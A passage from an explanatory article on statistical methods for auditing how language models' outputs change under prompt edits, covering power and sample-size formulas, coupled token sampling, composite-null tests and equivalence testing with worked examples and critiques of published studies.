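| Qwen 32B | 56% | 28% | 29% | 90% |

The last two columns use the same number of calls. Quadrupling the replicates had almost no effect on power, while quadrupling the paraphrases raised it greatly for most models. The exceptions include Qwen 0.6B, which always answered yes, and Qwen 1.7B and 4B, which answered yes about 97% of the time. Adding shoppers also helped little. With Mistral 14B, 10 shoppers and 20 paraphrases gave a power of 85%, whereas 50 shoppers and 5 paraphrases gave 49% with five times as many calls.

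### Gaps in the printed argument

Helm and Priebe support these results with a statistical model and three theorems, but parts of the theory do not match the experiment. In the printed model, the wording effect of paraphrase j is the same for message A and message B. If a phrasing adds 10 points to the rate of yes for both messages, those points cancel when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. Under the null hypothesis, only sampling noise remains, and it is independent between shoppers, so the sign test would be valid, contrary to their first theorem.

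The correlation arises only if each message has its own wording effects, as in the experiment, where the two messages used different sentences. If the phrasings of one message add 10 points and those of the other subtract 5, the difference between the messages shifts by 15 points for all 50 shoppers. When the model includes separate wording effects, the theorem's conclusion fits the experiment's results.

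The printed model does describe a different design that is useful for auditing, in which an auditor of spelling mistakes might write 20 wordings of an instruction and then misspell each one. Comparing each wording with its misspelled version largely cancels the effect of the wording itself, leaving only differences in how the mistakes affect different wordings. This works less neatly for a survey about sneakers and boots, because its two sets of sentences have no natural pairs.

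With only five paraphrases, a two-sided sign-flip test, which checks every possible pattern of signs, can never reject at the 0.05 level, so its power is zero rather than 49% or 66%. Suppose the five pair differences are +12, +9, +15, +4 and +7 points. All five are positive, but two of the 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign signs, all plus and all minus, give an average at least this far from zero. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe the same limit in economics in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, noting that a sign-flip test at the 5% level needs at least six clusters to have useful power.

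The printed algorithm samples sign patterns at random, so its p-value can fall below 0.05 by chance. With 1,000 patterns, this would happen only about 6% of the time even for the most one-sided data, so a different version of the test probably produced the figures. For example, shuffling all ten paraphrases freely between the messages allows 252 splits and a p-value as low as 0.008.

The third theorem has a related flaw. According to the theorem, the power approaches 100% as the number of shoppers grows, for any fixed number of paraphrases, even one. But with one pair, flipping the sign never changes the size of the statistic, so the p-value is always 1. At the 0.05 level, the claim is false for five or fewer pairs.

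With six or more pairs, the claim holds for the printed model, but not when each message has its own wording effects. Suppose there are six pairs, and wording effects give the pair differences a standard deviation equal to the true average difference. Each difference then has the right sign with probability 0.84, even with infinitely many shoppers. The test rejects only if all six signs agree, so its power can't exceed about 0.84⁶ = 35%. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, describe the same limit on power for psychology experiments in which all participants respond to the same sample of stimuli. Helm and Priebe's figures fit this pattern. With five paraphrases and five replicates, going from 10 to 50 shoppers raised the power for Mistral 14B only from 47% to 49%.

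### Paraphrases before replicates

Helm and Priebe measured the sign test's false alarms directly on messages with the same meaning, so that result does not depend on the theory. Their advice to add paraphrases before replicates also still holds, since it follows from the variance formula. Fifty shoppers, five paraphrases and five replicates already give 1,250 answers per message, so sampling noise contributes at most about 2 points to the standard error of the difference. More replicates can reduce only that contribution, not the variation between wordings.

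The exact power figures are less reliable, even for 20 paraphrases. The samples of 20 came from only 25 boot sentences, so any two samples had at least 15 sentences in common. A power of 100% is therefore better evidence about those 25 sentences than about newly written ones. Many of the sentences are also close copies, such as "I'm thinking about buying boots" and "I'm thinking about buying boots, specifically a pair". Adding near-duplicates increases the number of paraphrases without adding as many independent observations.

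Adding paraphrases is not always the first priority. It was in the shopper survey because wording effects were large and common to all the shoppers, but on MMLU Messing gained more from adding questions. A small pilot that crosses several questions with several wordings can show which kind of variation is largest. The pilot needs at least two replicates of each combination, even if one would be most efficient in the main audit, because sampling noise can't be separated from the other sources of variation with only one answer per combination. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for this on their benchmark.

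## How many samples a given change requires

After choosing the unit of analysis, the auditor must decide how many units to collect. For one prompt with a yes/no answer, the unit is a single answer, and a formula gives how many are needed. For an audit of many questions, the same calculation must also include the variance between questions.

### A formula for two rates

Let p and q be the true rates of "yes" for the original and perturbed prompts, and n the number of answers to each. The observed difference between the rates varies from one audit to the next with a standard error of

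s = √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/n).

A test at the 0.05 level rejects, roughly, when the observed difference exceeds 1.96s. If the true difference were exactly 1.96s, the observed one would fall short half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true difference must be larger by another 0.84s, because a normally distributed quantity is above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. Setting |p − q| = (1.96 + 0.84)s and solving for n gives

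n ≈ (z(1−α/2) + z(1−β))² [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

Here α is the false alarm rate, 1 − β is the power, and z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x. The first factor is about 7.85 at the usual settings and 10.5 at 90% power, so an auditor who wants 90% power needs a third more answers.

| True rate before and after the edit | Answers per prompt for 80% power |
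|---|---|
| 90% and 65% | 40 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Fisher's test is stricter than the formula assumes, so it needs about 2/|p − q| more answers per prompt, or 8 more for a 25-point gap and 200 more for a 1-point gap. The audit of the medical assistant therefore needed nearly 50 answers per prompt instead of 20. Chandrahas's evalci library includes a power function based on the same normal approximation, with a simulation option for items whose difficulty affects both sets of scores.

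### Why rare behaviors need the most answers

Safety audits often look for very rare behaviors, such as recommending a dangerous dose or helping with a crime. A given absolute gap is easier to detect when rates are near zero, because they vary less from sample to sample. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes 2,300 answers per prompt, while detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes 39,200. A 1-point rise rarely matters at 50%, but at 1% it doubles the number of harmful answers.

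For a small rate p, the formula gives about 23.5/p answers per prompt to detect a doubling. With that many answers, the auditor would expect about 24 harmful ones before the edit and 47 after it, whatever the value of p. With 20 answers per prompt and true rates of 1% and 2%, 55% of audits would find no harmful answers from either prompt.

A model that gives no harmful answers in an audit may still give them at a low rate. If the true rate were 1%, the auditor would see no harmful answers in 300 samples about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, seeing no harmful answers in n samples rules out rates above about 3/n at the 95% confidence level.

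### Estimating power by simulation

For free text, power depends on the embedding, the test statistic and how the answers change, so no general formula exists. Rauba and colleagues suggest making the number of answers proportional to 1/ω², where ω is the target effect size, but they don't give the constant an auditor would need to calculate that number.

The auditor can estimate power by planting a known change in real answers:

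1. Collect a pilot sample of answers to the original prompt.
2. Collect or write some changed answers, of the kind the audit should catch.
3. Choose the smallest share of changed answers worth detecting.
4. Draw k pilot answers at random, with replacement, as the "original" batch. Draw another k as the "perturbed" batch, and replace each of these with a changed answer with the chosen probability.
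5. Run the planned test, with the same embedding, statistic and number of reshuffles, and record whether it rejects.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 about 1,000 times. The share of rejections estimates the power, to within about 2.5 points.
7. Increase k until the power reaches 80%. Then set the share of changed answers to zero and check that the test rejects no more than about 5% of the time.

Suppose every pilot answer from the medical assistant advises seeing a doctor today, and the auditor wants to catch an edit that makes 20% of answers advise waiting. As in the earlier worked case for DBPA, similarities are high for answers with the same advice and low otherwise, and here the power can be calculated exactly. With 20 answers per prompt, four "wait" answers in the perturbed batch give p = 0.053 and five give p = 0.024, so the test rejects only if there are at least five, which happens 37% of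 the time. The power is 12% with 10 answers per prompt, 82% with 33, and 92% with 40.

An auditor needs 134 answers per prompt to catch an edit that changes only 5% of the answers, about four times as many as for an edit that changes 20%. The true ω falls by about the same factor, from 0.108 to 0.025. The number of answers needed is therefore roughly proportional to 1/ω in this example, whereas under the 1/ω² rule it would have grown by a factor of 18.

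If the real edit alters the answers more subtly than the planted examples in step 2, the audit will have less power than it had in the simulation.

### Changes in longer prompts

Power can also depend on prompt length. In an appendix, Rauba and colleagues repeated their persona experiment with prompts of 100 to 900 tokens. The table shows how many of the four medical and four other personas changed the answers significantly.

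| Prompt length in tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical personas | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other personas | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that changes are harder to detect in longer prompts. The decline is uneven, with five of the eight personas significant at both 200 and 600 tokens but none at 800 or 900. The average ω for the non-medical personas fell from 0.34 at 200 tokens to 0.19 at 900, about the same as for the medical ones.

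A short instruction such as "Act as a child" may have less influence on a model when the prompt also contains 900 tokens of other text. In that case, the model really is more robust to personas in long prompts. The answers may also have become more varied, which would hide a real effect. The published results can't separate these explanations. An auditor should run the pilot at the prompt lengths that users will send, because a sample size chosen with short prompts may be too small for long ones.

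### What a small audit can establish

A non-significant result from a small audit is weak evidence of robustness. Suppose the auditor initially thinks it equally likely that the spelling mistakes have no effect and that they cut the rate of "yes" from 90% to 65%. With 20 answers per prompt, the test would miss such a drop 64% of the time, so a non-significant result lowers the probability of a drop only from 50% to about 40%. If the test had 80% power, the same result would lower it to 17%.

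Significant results from small audits also exaggerate the change. With 20 answers per prompt, the smallest gap that Fisher's test can find significant is 25 points (20 yes against 15). If the true rates are 90% and 80%, the test gives a significant result only about 7% of the time, and every such result overstates the 10-point difference by a factor of at least 2.5. The average significant fall is 31 points, compared with about 11 when there are 200 answers per prompt.

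The estimate can even have the wrong sign. *Type S and M errors*, part of a guide to trial design, gives an example with a true effect of 2 points and a standard error of 8. A significant estimate must be at least about 16 points in size, eight times the true effect, and 24% of significant estimates have the wrong sign. With 78 answers per prompt and rates near 50%, an auditor would have the same standard error of 8 points. The University of Virginia Library's *type m error* page credits Andrew Gelman and John Carlin with the idea of calculating the risks of exaggeration and a wrong sign when designing a study.

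In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found underpowered experiments throughout natural language processing. They estimated that a typical translation test set of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a word-overlap score. They warn that significant improvements from small samples are likely to "exaggerate or reverse the true effect".

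An auditor who finds a large, significant change from only a few answers should therefore collect a new batch of answers and estimate the size of the change from that batch alone.

### Intervals for small samples and extreme rates

The sample-size formula relies on the same normal approximation as the textbook confidence interval. Bowyer and colleagues found 92.5% coverage with 100 data points, but that was an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the approximation is much worse near either end. If the true rate of yes answers is 2%, 74% of 15-answer samples contain no yes answers. The interval in those samples shrinks to the single point zero, so overall it can contain the true rate at most 26% of the time. The interval can also include impossible values, running from 77% to 103% for 18 yes answers out of 20.

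In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more extreme cases. More than half of the simulated rates were within 10 percentage points of 0 or 1. The table shows how often 95% intervals for a single rate contained the true value.

| Number of answers | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% |

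On small samples from real benchmarks, the textbook interval did better, with coverage of 85% at 15 answers and 95% at 100. Its reliability evidently depends on how extreme the rates are, which the auditor usually doesn't know in advance. The Wilson interval takes no extra work and works in both cases.

Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, for samples smaller than 100. Resampling can't produce an event that the sample doesn't contain, so a sample of 20 yes answers and no others gives an interval of zero width. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, applies these recommendations automatically and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

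The right method for estimating the difference between two rates depends on whether the answers are paired, meaning that each question gets one answer before the edit and one after. For paired yes/no answers, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, because its coverage never fell below 90% in any simulated condition. For two independent batches, the evalstats intervals are not yet validated, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which takes a few lines of code. The auditor assumes that every rate is equally likely before seeing the data, then draws thousands of plausible values for each prompt's true rate given the observed answers and subtracts one prompt's values from the other's. For 18 and 13 yes answers out of 20, the middle 95% of the differences run from about −2 to 47 points, close to the Newcombe interval given earlier.

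The same draws give a 97% probability that the misspelled prompt has the lower rate. This is compatible with Fisher's p-value of 0.13 because the calculation assigns zero probability to the two rates being exactly equal. The auditor therefore can't use it to determine whether the typos had any effect, only which direction is more likely if they did.

An auditor can also keep sampling until the confidence interval is narrow enough. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes this for software-engineering tests, with a limit on tokens used. The target width has to suit the behavior being tested. A Wilson interval narrows to 10 percentage points after only 35 clean answers, far too few to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

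### Giving both prompts the same random numbers

Auditors who run the model themselves can often reduce the number of answers they need with coupled sampling, which uses the same random numbers at each position in the answers to both prompts. Sampling software can choose a token by adding a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picking the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the chance of picking each token equals its probability.

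Suppose a one-word answer is "yes" with probability 90% before the edit and 65% after it. If the random numbers are 0.2 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", the totals before the edit are ln 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.09 for "yes" and ln 0.1 + 0.5 = −1.80 for "no", so the answer is "yes". After the edit the totals are −0.23 and −0.55, so the answer is still "yes". If the random number for "no" is 1.5 instead, the answer is "yes" before the edit and "no" after it. The answer never changes from "no" to "yes", because the edit lowers the total for "yes" and raises the total for "no" whatever the random numbers are.

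Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that, with two options, coupled answers disagree in only one direction, with a probability equal to the gap between the rates, which is 25% here. Independent answers would disagree 38% of the time, in both directions. Coupling doesn't change each prompt's own rate of "yes", so the expected difference stays the same, but the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the paired scores, in this example from 0.3175 to 0.1875 per pair.

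The auditor then needs a test that compares answers within pairs, such as the earlier one for 60 patients at temperature zero, which counts the changes in each direction. Coupled changes are all in the same direction, so six are enough for significance (p = 2/2⁶ = 0.03). The auditor therefore needs enough pairs to make six changes likely.

| True rates | Independent answers per prompt | Coupled pairs |
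|---|---|---|
| 90% and 65% | 40 | 31 |
| 90% and 80% | 196 | 78 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 78 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 790 |

Shuffling all the answers together loses the advantage of coupling, because it ignores which answers shared random numbers. Suppose 78 coupled pairs give 39 yes answers before the edit and 47 after it, with eight changes from no to yes and none the other way. The within-pair test gives p = 0.008, while Fisher's test on the pooled answers gives about 0.26.

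These savings are a best case. For one-word answers, the auditor could skip sampling and read the two probabilities directly, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out. Coupling is more useful when the model writes a longer answer before its verdict, but the benefit shrinks once the two answers diverge, because the model is then continuing different texts. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had a Llama model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and reused the same random numbers. The next sentence was identical, but the story later diverged and ended happily instead of sadly.

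Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how many fewer samples coupling needs when comparing models rather than prompts. On computer science questions, coupling two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters let them estimate the difference between the models' scores just as accurately with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. Comparing prompts that differ by a small edit should be like comparing similar models, though they did not test this.

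Pairing can also reveal effects that don't show up in averages. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex, keeping the random numbers used for sampling fixed. Incomes mostly stayed the same or fell for men changed to women, and mostly stayed the same or rose for women changed to men.

A shared seed is enough if the software draws fresh random numbers for each output position in the same way for every prompt. To change a word partway through an answer, as in the story, the auditor must also save the state of the random number generator at each position. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records the random numbers behind a piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt and reuses the same numbers. The method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers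 random numbers that could have produced an existing answer.

Each pair needs its own seed. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), sharing one seed across all the questions in a run pushed a Qwen model's multiple-choice answers toward the same letters, so the share of each letter varied between runs 11.8 times as much as it would have if the questions had been independent.

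Coupling rarely works on hosted services, because the auditor doesn't control the sampler. Some services accept a seed, but the provider used in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gave varying results even with a fixed seed.

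## Separating a detectable change from one that matters

An audit that collects too few answers misses changes that matter, but a very large sample also reveals changes too small to matter. Almost any edit to a prompt shifts the output distribution a little, because every token of the prompt enters the calculation of the next token's probabilities. The null hypothesis that the original and edited prompts produce exactly the same distribution is therefore almost always false, and a consistent test will reject it once the sample is large enough.

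The two versions of the question about R. A. Fisher, which Acharyya and colleagues present as differing only in whether his initials are written "RA" or "R.A.", had "yes" rates of 87.0% and 94.8%. Their sample was large enough to detect a gap of about 0.3 points. By the usual sample-size formula, 210 answers per version would have given 80% power to detect this 7.8-point gap. An auditor with 20 answers per version would usually miss it, while one with 1,000 would almost always detect it.

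The dots may not account for the whole gap, because in the caption that gives the two rates, the second question also ends "Was he a great man?" instead of "Was he great?". In a separate experiment that changed only the dots, Acharyya and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to describe why Fisher was a great statistician, then compared the embeddings of 100 answers per version with an energy test. The test still rejected equality more often than they thought desirable.

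A change can be statistically significant but too small to affect what someone should do, in which case it is not practically significant. To test for practical significance, the auditor has to replace the null hypothesis of exact equality with one that allows for harmless variation.

### Comparing a prompt with a range of wordings

Acharyya and colleagues replace the single original prompt with a set of wordings that the user regards as equivalent. Their null hypothesis is that the new prompt's rate of "yes" lies between the lowest rate, a, and the highest rate, b, that these wordings produce. Statisticians call a null hypothesis that allows more than one value composite. The auditor doesn't know a and b, so the test relies on a sample:

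1. Draw m wordings at random from the set.
2. Collect r answers to each wording, and r answers to the new prompt.
3. Find the smallest gap between the new prompt's rate of "yes" and that of any sampled wording. This is the test statistic.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the gap exceeds a tolerance ε.

Suppose five wordings of the medical assistant's question produce "yes" rates of 84%, 88%, 90%, 93% and 96%, and the misspelled prompt produces 81%. The nearest wording is 3 points away, so with a tolerance of 5 points the test does not reject. If the misspelled prompt had produced 65%, the test would have rejected, because the gap would have been 19 points.

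A smaller tolerance requires more wordings. Suppose the wordings' rates are spread evenly between a and b, a range of 10 points, and the auditor can measure them exactly. If the new prompt's rate is at one end of the range, a random wording falls within the tolerance ε of it with probability ε/(b − a). A false alarm occurs if all m wordings fall further away, which has probability (1 − ε/(b − a))^m. Keeping this probability below 5% requires at least 5 wordings for a tolerance of 5 points, 14 for 2 points and 29 for 1 point.

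Using more wordings requires collecting more answers to each, because one of many noisy estimates is likely to land near the new prompt's rate by chance and hide a real change.

The method's guarantee assumes that the wordings' rates are spread evenly between a and b, but Acharyya and colleagues acknowledge that the rates they measured were not. If most wordings have rates of about 95% and a few have rates of 85%, a small sample may miss the few, and a harmless prompt with a rate of 85% will then look like a real change. The method also handles only yes/no answers, and Acharyya and colleagues leave free text to future work.

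### Statistician, geneticist and eugenicist

To try the test, Acharyya and colleagues wrote 72 versions of the prompt "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he a great man?" They varied Fisher's title, the form of his name and the verb ("was a" or "worked as a"), and sometimes replaced "statistician" with "biostatistician". They collected 333,333 answers to each version from Llama-3-8B.

The test largely stopped rejecting the version with "R.A.". It had high power when the researchers changed "statistician" to "eugenicist", which is the result a user would want, since Fisher's views on eugenics are controversial. It had less power for "geneticist" and needed a larger budget to detect that change. For budgets under 2 million calls, the researchers' bound on the false alarm rate exceeds their chosen level of 10%, so some of the apparent power may be extra false alarms.

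The experiment reportedly required about 20 million calls (72 × 333,333 is nearer 24 million) and 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and cost $200. That is affordable for a small model giving one-word answers, but the same number of calls to a large hosted model would cost far more.

### Does the guarantee cover the reported setting?

For a budget of 5 million calls, Acharyya and colleagues report a test with m = 26 wordings, r = 192,307 answers to each and a tolerance of 8.5 points. The estimated range of harmless rates ran from 89.8% to 100%. Their second theorem bounds the false alarm rate by

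(1 − (ε − √(ln r / r)) / (b − a))^m + 2m/√r.

The first term covers the chance that no sampled wording is close enough, and is practically zero here. The second term, which covers errors in the estimated rates, is 52/√192,307 ≈ 0.119. This by itself exceeds the level of 0.1, so the theorem does not guarantee that the test is valid. The algorithm as printed accepts the setting because it checks 2m/r, which is only 0.0003, instead of 2m/√r. Using 20 wordings with 250,000 answers each, about the same total number of answers, would have satisfied the theorem, with a second term of 0.08.

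The theorem also requires ε to be smaller than 1 − b, which is impossible when b is 100%. This problem matters less because the bound on false alarms holds without that condition.

The actual false alarm rate was probably far below 10%, because the bound allows for errors of 0.8 points in gaps that have a standard error of about 0.1 points. An auditor could therefore use far fewer answers than the theorem requires. For a 10-point range and a tolerance of 5 points, 20 wordings with 2,000 answers each would probably be enough, or 42,000 calls including the 2,000 for the new prompt.

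The width of the tolerance is a more serious problem. The test adds 8.5 points to a range that is already 10 points wide, so it would reject only if the rate of "yes" fell below about 82%. The estimated range may also be too wide because of noise in the pilot, which used 20 wordings and 50 answers to each. If all 20 wordings had a true rate of 95%, the lowest estimate would typically be about 88% and the highest 100%. The researchers searched for tolerances up to the width of the estimated range, so this noise can make the final test more lenient.

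### Making the auditor prove that the change is small

A test with a composite null can still only provide evidence of a change. If it doesn't reject the null, the edit may be harmless or the sample may be too small. To show that an edit made no important difference, an auditor has to take as the null hypothesis that it did make one, and then reject that hypothesis.

In equivalence testing, the auditor first chooses an equivalence margin δ, the largest change that is too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true change is at least δ in either direction. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) traces the idea to drug approval, where the maker of a generic drug has to show that the drug's bioavailability is close enough to the original's.

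The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The auditor uses one test to try to rule out a fall of δ or more, and the other to try to rule out a rise of δ or more. They declare equivalence only if both tests reject, and report the larger of the two p-values. Running two tests requires no correction, because the true change can't be both a large fall and a large rise. Knopov and Shvai prove that both tests reject at the 0.05 level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

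Suppose the medical assistant's owner can accept a shift of up to 10 points, and the auditor collects 500 answers to each prompt. The original prompt gets 450 yes answers (90%) and the misspelled one gets 420 (84%). The fall is 6 points, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/500 + 0.84 × 0.16/500) ≈ 2.1 points. The 90% interval is 6 ± 1.645 × 2.1, or 2.5 to 9.5 points, which is within the 10-point margin, and the TOST p-value is 0.03. Fisher's test on the same answers rejects exact equality with p below 0.01. So the spelling mistakes lower the rate of "yes", but by less than the owner's margin.

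With a 10-point margin, the two kinds of test can combine in four ways:

| Answers per prompt | Share of yes | 90% interval for the fall, in points | Detectable change? | Equivalent within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% and 89% | −2.2 to 4.2 | No | Yes |
| 500 | 90% and 84% | 2.5 to 9.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 90% and 75% | 11.1 to 18.9 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 90% and 80% | −1.6 to 21.6 | No | No |

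In the third row the whole interval lies beyond the margin, so the auditor can conclude that the change is too large. The fourth row is inconclusive, so the auditor needs more answers. If only a fall would be harmful, the auditor can run just the test that rules out a large fall, called a non-inferiority test. The auditor can also build a margin into a sequential test, which checks the answers as they arrive.

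### The cost of a narrow margin

Equivalence within a narrow margin takes many answers. If the edit truly has no effect, 80% power requires about

n ≈ (1.645 + 1.28)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / δ²

answers per prompt. The 1.28 gives each one-sided test 90% power, because both have to reject. With a "yes" rate of 90% for both prompts, this comes to 154 answers per prompt for a margin of 10 points, 617 for 5 points and 15,400 for 1 point. A real but acceptable change makes equivalence harder to show. If the edit lowers the rate by 5 points and the margin is 10, the auditor needs about 540 answers per prompt.

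*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a similar formula for checking whether a compressed model is as accurate as the original on the same questions. For a 2-point margin on MMLU, the formula gives 2,164 questions for 80% power. But 80% is the power of each of the two one-sided tests separately. When the true difference is zero, each test fails to reject 20% of the time and they never fail together, so both reject only 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,000 questions.

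Small studies can have almost no chance of showing equivalence. In an experiment by Knopov, two training methods with two runs each scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, but two one-sided tests (TOST) with a margin of 0.01 did not show equivalence (p = 0.33). Knopov and Shvai later calculated that such a design would show equivalence about 3% of the time, and that 80% power would require 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

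Many published comparisons are similarly inconclusive. Singh analyzed 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals, and 1,207 of them showed neither equivalence within 2 points nor a detectable difference. Singh also examined 16 published claims that compression had left a model's quality essentially unchanged, and none used a numerical margin set in advance.

### The same puzzles in English and Korean

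In *NOLLI* (2026), Choi, Park and colleagues used TOST to test whether the language of a puzzle affects a model's accuracy. They generated eight types of logic puzzle in English and Korean with the same software and settings, 2,400 puzzles per language. Among the twelve models that scored well enough to include, English accuracy minus Korean accuracy ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and all twelve passed the equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

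Three of the puzzle types used the same underlying puzzles in both languages, which gave 900 pairs per model. Gemini 3.1, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did significantly better in English, and EXAONE-4.0 did significantly better in Korean, according to McNemar's test, which compares the number of puzzles a model solved only in English with the number it solved only in Korean. The differences were between 2.4 and 4.8 points, well within the margin. Choi and colleagues describe these models as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

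The evidence that the four models differ is modest, because the p-values were between 0.01 and 0.04 and none would remain significant after correcting for testing twelve models. The full set of 2,400 puzzles per language gives stronger evidence for two of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 49.5% in English and 44.5% in Korean, Qwen3.5-27B scored 58.3% and 53.5%, and both gaps have p-values below 0.001. These two models would also fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, while the other ten would pass before any correction for multiple tests.

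Choi and colleagues took the 10-point margin from their benchmark's design, which defines each level of difficulty as a target accuracy plus or minus 10 points. A smaller gap is finer than the benchmark's scale of difficulty, but it could still matter to a user. Solar-100B solved only 14.7% of the English puzzles, so a 10-point drop would eliminate more than two-thirds of its correct answers. Choi and colleagues note that equivalence within this margin does not imply equal accuracy.

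Some researchers set a threshold for the estimated change without testing for equivalence. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) rewrote the quantities in math problems, for example giving a length in centimeters instead of meters, and highlighted gaps that were significant and larger than 3 points. This worked well for clear cases. Mistral Small 4 lost 28.1 points when the units changed, while one version of Qwen3.5-9B lost only 1.4 points (interval 0.4 to 2.5) when decimals became percentages or vice versa. But GPT-OSS-20B lost 2.6 points (interval 1.6 to 3.7) when the units changed. The estimate is below the threshold, but the interval includes losses of more than 3 points.

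### A p-value of 0.975 is not evidence of sameness

Other researchers set no margin and treat a high p-value as proof that nothing changed. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) added typing errors to benchmark questions, altering up to half the words in each. To check whether the altered questions still resembled the originals, they compared word frequencies in the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The p-value was 0.975, and they concluded that both sets "follow the same underlying distribution".

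A high p-value shows only that the test statistic did not detect a difference. If two datasets share a distribution, p-values of 0.975 or more are no more common than p-values of 0.025 or less, so a value near 1 is not evidence that the distributions are the same. The statistic may also be unable to detect typos. If it is computed only from a list of word frequencies, without the words themselves, replacing every "dividend" with "divideend" would leave the list unchanged.

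Kodavali and Singh found that typing errors reduced the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini on MMLU by up to 10.6%. A model can also produce very different results on two datasets with similar word counts.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) makes the same mistake about a model's behavior. One of its models showed no statistically significant bias toward longer research ideas, and the paper describes this result as "confirming its robustness". To support that claim, the researchers would have needed to choose a margin for negligible bias and show that the confidence interval for the bias lay inside it.

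### Who decides what counts as the same?

The main objection to both remedies is that someone has to choose the margin or the set of equivalent wordings, and could choose whatever makes the model pass. Published results show how much depends on the margin:

- *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested whether nine measures of a hosted model's bias had changed. With a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, five of the nine were equivalent. With a margin of 0.10, none were.
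- *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of model designs by their loss, a measure of prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent within 0.02, and all ten within 0.03.
- Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, compared how far eight models' answers departed from expert references. All 28 pairs of models were equivalent within 5 points, and 24 within 3 points.

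Even a careful researcher can use the wrong margin. Singh had committed in advance to using a claim's own margin if it stated one, and 2 points otherwise. No claim stated a margin, so 2 points should have applied to all of them, but Singh at first used the largest difference each source had reported. This raised the number of claims that appeared to rest on too few questions from one to five. Singh later withdrew this reading and published an account of how it had changed the headline result.

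A common convention is to set the margin at 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. *GENIE* (2026) does this when testing whether paraphrasing changes a measure of novelty. This is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the consequences of a change. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are dangerous. If each answer is scored as dangerous or not, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, so the margin is 2 points. An auditor could then declare the model's behavior equivalent before and after an edit that nearly tripled its rate of dangerous answers.

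*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) better justifies its margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about 0.2 standard deviations but also smaller than the typical disagreement between human raters. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points, but narrower margins would have been a more useful check, because anything equivalent within 3 points is automatically equivalent within wider margins. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) states that its margin of 10 percentage points has no documented rationale based on deployment costs or statistical power.

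For the medical assistant, someone who understands the harm, such as a clinician, should set the margin, not the company selling the model. If 1,000 patients a day need to see a doctor, a 10-point fall means the assistant will wrongly tell 100 more of them that they can wait. Before anyone has seen the results, the clinician can decide whether that is acceptable.

Deciding which wordings are equivalent also takes judgment. Acharyya and colleagues counted "biostatistician" as equivalent to "statistician" but not "geneticist", although Fisher worked in both statistics and genetics. Adding one odd wording with a "yes" rate of 60% would widen the null hypothesis to include every rate from 60% to the top of the range. Fragile models also pass more easily, because the more a model's answers vary across trivial rewordings, the wider the range and the harder it is for any edit to fall outside it.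 An auditor should therefore publish the wordings and each one's rate along with the verdict, since a wide range is itself a sign of poor robustness.

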